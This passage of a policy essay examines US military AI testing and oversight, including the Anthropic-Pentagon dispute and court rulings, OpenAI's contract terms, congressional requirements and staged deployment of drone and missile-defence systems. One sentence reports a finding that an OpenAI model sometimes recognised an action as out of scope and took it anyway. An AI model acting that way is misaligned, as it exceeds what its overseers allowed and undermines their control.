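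GAO can't stop a project. It recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with a shortage of responsible-AI staff. The department agreed to both, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the delay means little yet. Neither recommendation would make a project wait for test results.

Audits are also slow. This one ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the report. Suppliers release several generations of frontier models in that time. An audit can show whether a council meets or an office has enough staff, but it will usually come too late to keep a particular model out of service.

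### Fewer testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge new weapons independently of the services that wanted them. On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He wrote that an internal review had found that the office performed redundant and non-essential functions that no law required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

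Some of this work may have duplicated the services' own tests, as Hegseth says, because the office's purpose was to provide a second look. A service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to interpret doubtful results generously. The staff cut also came at a bad time for AI, only about six months after the office issued its manual on testing AI-enabled systems, and it left half as many people to apply the manual.

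The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is even smaller. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions, including one for an ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The shortage of expertise is longstanding. In an earlier report on the department's AI workforce, GAO noted that in 2021 a national commission had called the talent deficit one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025.

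The restructuring also changed whom the CDAO answers to. Until August 2025 it reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, and it now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO is responsible both for deploying AI across the department and for checking that the department does so responsibly. The division has a similar double task. Officials told GAO that it was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. If a model does badly in its tests, the same officials have to choose between these aims.

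Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He is right about most responsible AI work, because a commander gains nothing from a program that fails in snow. The staff shortage therefore harms the military performance Hegseth wants, as well as compliance with responsible AI tenets.

Some obstacles would remain even with a full staff. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, and the Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. The lack of tools is especially serious for critical systems, because the military does much of its targeting on classified networks.

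The standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered could help. Officials had to deliver them by 3 October, but only within the government, so outsiders can't tell whether they met the deadline. Using the methods will also require testers, whom the department has been cutting.

### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier often knows more about its model's faults than any government office. In 2026 Anthropic refused to sell its model, Claude, without limits on two uses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the uncontested facts of the dispute.

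American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

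In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in a series of emails to Michael. He argued that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On 15 January he wrote that the proposals came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

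Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

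Amodei refused on 26 February, saying some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

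Central Command nevertheless used Claude in the campaign against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented this even if the department had accepted them, because they covered lethal autonomous warfare and people approved the strikes in Iran. The limits permitted decision support, where the best-documented failures have occurred.

### Reliability and the supplier's veto

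Amodei's claim about reliability is plausible. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that a newer OpenAI model sometimes identified an action as out of scope and took it anyway. Nobody has published test results showing that a general-purpose model can safely choose targets by itself. His claim covers only today's models, so better evidence could overturn it.

But Anthropic had other reasons besides reliability. It said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, and it objected to mass surveillance partly because existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. That objection would remain as models improved, because a more reliable model would be better at surveillance. An official could fairly suspect that Anthropic would keep the limit on weapons too, whatever the tests showed. A contract that named the test results needed to lift that limit would have removed this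 suspicion.

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not software companies, have the right to decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, and Congress makes the laws of war binding on American troops. Trump put it more crudely when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Company limits could also cause practical problems. For example, a ship's defensive gun may have to fire at incoming missiles before the crew can react. It is debatable whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and a captain can't wait for a company's lawyers to settle it. If a dozen suppliers each set their own limits, commanders might not know what their software was allowed to do.

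These arguments explain why the department might refuse to buy a model with limits attached, but they don't show that Anthropic held a veto over operations. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The limits were also visible before anyone signed. During the appeal in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government unhappy with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

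Each side also lacked information it needed to judge the risk. Anthropic knew more about the failure rate p in the inequality v > p × L, at least in its own tests, but it couldn't see what the military did with Claude. The department knew far more about the value v of an operation and the loss L from a mistake. A sound decision about autonomous weapons would have needed both sides' information, but the negotiation turned into a dispute over who could overrule whom.

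### Two designations and two rulings

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington. The company had to challenge them in different courts, and the results conflict:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on procurement security |
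| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, part of which it had since abandoned. Lin agreed that the department is free to choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. A week later, Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains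 a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that in April the court refused to suspend the second designation but agreed that the case should be decided quickly. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". In September, the majority held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk.

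Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the majority upheld the designation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In California, the government had relied on a similar incident from 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

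The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies to every supplier. Any company that trains a model can influence it, and no buyer can tell from the parameters what the company has done. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If Anthropic's model is a security risk because it is opaque, so are its competitors' models. Changing suppliers does not remove this risk, but testing each new version before use could reduce it.

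The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed it (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

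Two days later the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until the court acts.

### The terms other companies accepted

Hegseth was largely right that other suppliers would accept his terms. Google accepted them for classified work, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted a similar standard in February. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic and soon published part of it.

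OpenAI's agreement allowed all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot. The department can also rewrite the directive whenever it likes, and relaxing it might weaken the contractual limit too.

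OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on board weapons. This is a stronger safeguard in one respect, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. But it doesn't stop a program at headquarters from choosing the drone's target before launch.

After what happened to Anthropic, a company that wants to impose limits has to consider losing its other defence business. NSPM-11's threat to terminate contracts adds to the pressure. Companies can still decline to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that gives them no say over how troops use the models they do release.

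### What Congress has required

Congress could write a testing rule that Hegseth would have to follow, because his Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutes. So far it has mostly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, also requires notice of waivers. Members of Congress can then object, hold hearings or cut funding, but the department doesn't need their permission first.

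The 2026 act also orders a team within the department to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. This is the closest Congress has come to the assurance-first position for models in general, but the department can keep deploying models in the meantime. On Hegseth's schedule, a model released in the month he issued his strategy could have been in use for almost two years when the first assessments are due.

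The 2025 act's statement of policy on nuclear weapons did not require tests of the warning and advisory software that might shape the president's decision.

In a letter of 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed "growing concern" that agencies had put faster adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Military Times reports that Reed has also called on Congress to provide "standards, and rules of the road". GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older GAO recommendations, which include defining who is responsible for AI activities and setting a timetable for identifying the AI workforce. These steps would be useful, but requiring critical systems to keep failures below a stated rate before use would do more to hold back unproven models. By contrast, the Senate committee's bill for an autonomous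 warfare command would make testing less independent.

### Whether accountability can replace evidence

Commanders are the last people who can hold a system back. Under the April targeting doctrine, they remain responsible for what their forces strike. Military staff will sometimes stop an operation when they discover how weak the evidence is, as officers did when they called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. But Hegseth's rules on exercise budgets and on rejecting counter-drone requests put cautious commanders at a disadvantage even before anyone knows whether their caution was justified.

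Defenders of the chain of command argue that this arrangement can work without elaborate technical proof. Officers have always used imperfect weapons, and the prospect of answering for a disaster makes them careful. A commander can also respond to things no tester foresaw, such as refugees moving into a building overnight. And deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political and military judgement that engineers have no authority to make.

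All of this is true, but responsibility gives a commander a motive to be careful without telling her how often the system fails. Take the earlier example of a program whose failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.7%, with v = 1 and L = 200. The average rate is 0.4%, so a commander who can't tell which version she has expects to gain 0.2 per use and fields it. Now suppose that she will also lose her career if it hits the wrong building, and that she counts this as an extra loss K. She will refuse the program if

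0.004 × (200 + K) > 1,

which is the case whenever K is above 50. But then she refuses the good version along with the bad one, even though the good one would gain 0.8 per use. Harsher punishment makes her less willing to use any program, whereas a test would let her use the good version and reject the bad one.

Holding someone accountable for harm also depends on evidence gathered before it happened. Armies and courts usually blame an officer for harm he knew about or should have foreseen. If nobody measured a model's failure rate, the officer can reasonably say he had no way of knowing it. Blame is also hard to assign when many people contributed to a mistake. For the Minab strike, critics could blame those who kept the database, the software's maker or the people who approved the target. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has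 "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

Daniels concludes that troops need to learn an AI system's limits through testing and training, because they will have to decide when to use it and when delegating a decision to it would be wrong. A commander needs the test results to exercise real judgement, since otherwise she depends on the supplier's assurances or her own impression of how the software has behaved so far.

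The Pentagon's older safety practice already combines an official's authority to accept risk with engineers' assessment of it. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official may accept a high risk on behalf of the department, but engineers must first describe and rate the hazard so that he knows what he is accepting. Hegseth could apply the same practice to AI by requiring the officer who approves a critical use to sign for a measured failure rate and the conditions under which it was measured. This would not give any company or engineer a veto.

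## Deployment by stages and by function

The best argument for fielding AI early is that officers can accept responsibility for a failure rate only if someone has measured it, and some failures appear only once troops use a system. This argument is much stronger where an army can learn a lot from mistakes that do little harm than where mistakes kill people and it learns almost nothing from them. An army can therefore take a middle position by fielding AI early where errors are reversible and do little harm, and demanding more evidence as the potential harm grows.

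### Learning in operators' hands

Soldiers use equipment when tired, combine it with other equipment and face an enemy who adapts, so they find problems that developers didn't expect or test for. Ukrainian troops found that the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Anduril, struggled against Russian jamming of satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Developers can jam signals on a test range too, but they can't reproduce future changes in Russian jamming.

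Operators also have to learn how to use a new system. Janes describes an experimental US Air Force unit that flew Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft, on daily sorties with a test wing. The unit ran the checks before and after flights, loaded weapons and gave the aircraft its tasks. Such crews find out which jobs take too long and which instructions confuse people, problems that engineers flying their own product may never notice.

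Learning from a mistake takes five steps:

1. The system makes the mistake.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. That person reports it to someone who can act on it.
4. Engineers find the cause and correct it.
5. The unit receives the new version and checks that the correction works.

Nothing improves if any step fails, and people have to survive the first one. Let L be the loss from each failure, d the chance that users notice it, and r the chance that they report one they have noticed. On average, a fault will occur 1/(d × r) times before engineers hear of it, so finding out about it costs

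L / (d × r).

The illustrative losses used earlier were 20 for a badly planned convoy and 200 for a wrongly nominated building. If staff notice 90% of convoy mistakes and report 80% of those, engineers hear of a fault after an average of 1.4 failures, with a total loss of 28. If officers learn of only one wrong strike in ten and report half of those, engineers hear of the fault after an average of 20 wrong strikes, with a total loss of 4,000. A rarer fault takes longer to reach these totals but does not change them.

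Reporting is the step that commanders can improve most easily. Troops stop filing reports if nothing comes of them. Hegseth's drone memorandum of July 2025 has a sensible provision for this. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*, the department's "Blue List" of drones and components is to include updated test results and lessons from training, so units can see what others have found.

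### Field trials that went wrong

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. Boats rejected their inputs and idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this part of The Wall Street Journal's report. The Daily Upside says more than a dozen boats idled. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

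A separate test off California that July also failed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

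A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Testers examining each program separately could easily have missed those breakdowns. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood by the safety of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

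Anduril's drones have had other accidents. An interceptor crash in August 2025 started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that November, according to The Daily Upside. Mid Bay News reports that a Ghost X spun out of control and hit the ground near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor fault that it has since repaired.

Anduril replied that trials are for finding failures. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote, adding that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. Reuters quoted its spokesperson calling test failures "a natural – and intentional – part of that process". A journalist expressed a similar view in Semafor, saying that if the worst criticism of Anduril was that its products sometimes fail in testing, the company was doing very well.

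Anduril is right about this in general, because a trial that never produces a failure is probably too easy. But outsiders can't judge the "tiny fraction" claim without the results of all the tests. The company said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. The reply also doesn't address the sailors' complaint, which was partly about what the company's representatives had told them, and a buyer learns little from a trial if the supplier gives a misleading account of it.

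The Navy was also buying boats faster than it was learning about their faults. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was already building dozens of boats a month. Engineers can correct software on every boat at once, but a fault in the hull or wiring would have gone into dozens more boats each month until someone found it.

Drone boats are among the best systems to learn from through staged deployment because they carry no crew and it is obvious when one stops. Errors in a target list are harder to notice, since a list that wrongly includes a school looks the same as one that doesn't.

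### Four criteria and five cases

The amount of evidence a use of AI needs before troops start relying on it depends partly on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how long a person has to check the output before it does harm, and whether anyone will find out afterwards if the output was right.

| Use | Severity | Reversibility | Time for a check | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
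| Logistics assistant | Usually low | Usually reversible | Hours or days | Good: a missing convoy gets noticed |
| Target-ranking tool | High | Reversible only before the strike | Minutes to days | Poor: often nobody learns who was in the building |
| Ship's missile defence under saturation attack | High, whether it fires wrongly or fails to fire | Irreversible | Seconds | Plentiful on false alarms, scarce on real attacks |
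| Drone that has lost its link | Low if unarmed, high if armed | Depends on what it does next | None until the link returns | Poor if the drone and its records are lost |
| Nuclear warning aid | Extreme | Irreversible | Minutes | Almost none on real attacks |

For the logistics assistant, all four criteria favour early use. If a plan sends diesel to a unit with no vehicles, an officer can notice the error, correct it and report it. The answer would change if the same assistant decided which battalion got the last artillery shells during a battle, since troops could die before a second delivery arrived.

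The criteria count just as clearly against relying on the nuclear warning aid. Users could learn from its false alarms, as long as these didn't trigger a war, but not from real attacks, so it should serve at most as a separate check on other alarms.

Severity, reversibility and feedback all count against early use of a target-ranking tool. The time available to check its output depends on the target. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive off within minutes, but a barracks will still be there tomorrow, so giving reviewers only 17 seconds to check it is the commander's choice. Staff could therefore use the tool fairly early to find fixed sites that analysts then investigate from scratch, but using its list almost directly for strikes would require much stronger evidence.

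A person can't check what a drone does after it loses its link, but can decide much of it before launch. An unarmed drone can fly home, as long as its route avoids places where it might look like an attack. For an armed drone, the criteria conflict with military value. An enemy can use a jammer to defeat a drone that always breaks off when it loses contact, but if the drone may look for new targets, nobody can stop it from choosing a civilian one, such as a bus. One compromise is to give it a few minutes to finish attacking a specific target that an operator has already approved, and forbid it to choose another. The drone still has to recognise the approved target at close range, and testers can measure how reliably it does so.

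### When waiting for a human is fatal

Missile defence is the hardest of the five cases because a mistake would be serious enough to require a human check, but the attack is too fast to allow one. In a saturation attack, the enemy fires so many missiles at once that the crew cannot deal with them one by one. Suppose a ship's radar detects 12 missiles 27 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 90 seconds. If the ship's own weapons need the last 30 seconds, the crew have a minute to approve 12 shots. At ten seconds per approval, they can approve only six, and nothing will stop the other six missiles.

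But automatic fire can destroy an airliner. Let h be the chance that an object the software calls a missile really is one. If a missile that nobody stops kills 50 sailors on average, and a wrong shot kills 200 passengers, firing without a check saves lives on balance only when

50 × h > 200 × (1 − h),

or when h is above 80%. The same software can be on either side of that line. When 12 fast objects appear together low over the water during a war, h may be close to 100%. When a single object appears over a busy shipping lane in peacetime, h may be 1%, because airliners are common there and attacks are not.

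The crew can therefore decide earlier. The captain enables automatic fire for a particular sector and period, when an attack is likely and civilian aircraft have left, and disables it afterwards. This doesn't remove the danger completely. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in a war zone where the crews had good reason to expect missiles.

Shortage of time during an attack is a reason not to wait for a person, but it also strengthens the case for testing beforehand, because nobody will be there to catch the software's mistakes. Engineers can fly target drones at the ship and replay recorded tracks of airliners through the software. The criteria conflict fully only if war comes before those tests are finished. The captain then has to choose between a weapon that may hit the wrong aircraft and a crew that can't shoot fast enough. By the break-even inequality, automatic fire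 can be justified while the ship is under attack, even with evidence that would be far too weak for a routine patrol.

### The tools of staged release

The lowest-risk first stage is to run a system beside the human process without letting it affect anything. A ranking tool receives the same images as the analysts and produces a list that nobody acts on, and another team later establishes which entries were right. At 30 nominations a day, the team would have 600 in 20 days. If none was wrong, that would support a claim that the tool makes at most one error in 200. A ship can run the same kind of test with its gun disconnected, which would show when the software mistakes an airliner for a missile without putting the airliner at risk.

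This method has two gaps. If the tool and the analysts rely on the same outdated database, both will identify the same wrong building. And because nobody acts on the tool's output, the trial can't show whether officers would have caught its errors. In a second stage, officers could write down their own judgement before seeing the tool's output, then say whether they would change it. A command would learn how often officers correct the tool's errors and how often they abandon a correct judgement after seeing its output.

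The next limits cover where troops may use the system and against what targets. In a hypothetical case, each brigade uses a program 100 times a day, a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, and users report half of the failures. Engineers take ten days to correct the fault after the first report, and units keep using the program meanwhile.

| | One brigade | Twenty brigades |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first report | 20 days | 1 day |
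| Failures up to that report | 2 | 2 |
| Further failures during the correction | 1 | 20 |

The first row gives some support to the case for speed, because fielding the program everywhere finds the fault 19 days sooner. The drawback is that every unit then has the faulty program until the correction arrives. Rollback, or returning to the previous version, would avoid most of this problem if units could do it within an hour of the first report. To do that, they need the old version installed and working, and someone with the authority to order the change without asking the supplier.

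A system limited to one area must also suit that area. At the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*, an official said that some ways of stopping drones that suit a battlefield are "just not well-suited here in the homeland". American police forces already work under rules of this kind. The FCC, the US communications regulator, describes a list of approved counter-drone systems by make and model, with restrictions on the operation of each.

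A time-bound approval ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so the office that wants the system has to produce new evidence. This works only if the unit has enough manual skill to do without the system once the approval ends. The 18th Airborne Corps's 20 or so targeting staff could not do the work of 2,000 by hand, so their commander would have a strong reason to keep the tool running if its approval lapsed. Regular exercises without the software would show how much of the work a staff can still do and which targets it should handle first.

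### The counter-drone memorandum in practice

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones is a real case of conditional approval. He had reasons to hurry, because in January the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) had warned about gaps in protection at American bases, and unauthorised drones had since flown over several of them.

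The central provision resembles staged release. It allows interim approval for systems whose tests point to low or manageable risk, so troops can use them while others complete the longer-term documentation, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials must also use test results and safety measures that another service or agency has already accepted. In March, the task force in charge adopted common guidelines for counter-drone tests, which should make such results easier to compare, according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA, JIATF-401 Expand Counter-UAS Collaboration*. Hegseth does not count a delivery as a success until operators have the training and permissions to use the equipment lawfully and safely.

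Other provisions favour approval. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Vincent reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected copy of 5 November kept this approach. It mostly removed references to a deputy general counsel, so completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon's release, as printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives no figure for a manageable failure rate and no maximum length for an interim approval. It says the rules for using the weapons stay the same.

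Two incidents in Texas in February show what can go wrong with such weapons. Near El Paso, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a counter-drone laser at what it took for a cartel's drone. An official told NPR that the target appeared to have been a party balloon, according to Michigan Public (2026), whereas Fortune (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. The aviation authorities closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Within two weeks, about 50 miles away, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. Neither account blames AI, but both incidents show that identifying the target can be the hard part of shooting down a drone.

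In November, five departments agreed on a common process for testing and deploying these systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess their risks and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. The FAA has also completed a safety assessment of the military's laser. Hegseth said the work on the border had shown that lasers "can be deployed rapidly and safely alongside civilian aviation". The FAA doesn't buy the weapons, and its review places a real condition on deploying them. But the review is about danger to aircraft and navigation, so a laser could pass it and still shoot down another friendly drone. The departments did not publish their agreement, as DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian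 safety* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't check whether it covers identification.

### Permanent exceptions and wartime delay

Supporters of assurance-first object that temporary approvals tend to become permanent. The Army had this problem decades ago with conditional releases, which let it send deficient equipment to units if users urgently needed it and there was a plan to correct the faults. GAO's *Army Acquisition Controls*, from 1991, found that users had not justified an urgent need in 49 of the 81 cases it reviewed, and that the Army never corrected some of the faults. The review boards were also not independent enough of the offices buying the equipment. According to GAO, the Army responded by asking for better justifications and assigning one of its agencies to track the corrections and report delays. Conditions on an approval are therefore most useful when someone outside the programme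 has to check that they are met.

Agencies can also remove deadlines they have set. In 2026 the FCC removed the 31 December end date from its conditional approvals for foreign-made drones and drone parts. Those approvals concern security risks from suppliers, not whether the drones work, but an army could extend a deadline for an AI model just as easily.

Uses also spread from one place to another. Under Hegseth's memorandum, an approval in one place speeds up approval for commanders who face "the same threat" elsewhere. The same small drone may threaten both a desert training range and a base beside an airport, but a jammer that is harmless at the range could disrupt airliners' navigation near the airport. Officials can limit this spread by naming the place and type of target in each approval and treating any other use as a new request.

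Supporters of faster deployment object that deploying in stages is too slow for war. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), the task force's spokesperson said that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ...". An enemy may change tactics before a system has finished its second stage, and other brigades go without a useful program while only one has it.

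Officials can make grading faster by deciding the easy cases quickly. UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* reports that the FAA has approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone deployments, and that approval of some police systems may take only 24 hours. Decisions can be that quick when reviewers already know the equipment and there are enough reviewers. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since Hegseth cut its staff.

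Armed forces can also plan their wartime stages in peacetime. A navy, for example, could decide in advance which tests of a ship's missile defence a captain may skip once an attack has begun, and when that permission lapses. If a new kind of drone that no plan foresaw is killing troops, and the only defence against it is almost untested, a commander would be right to use that defence the same day. The commander can still start in one sector, keep friendly aircraft out of it and have someone record every shot.
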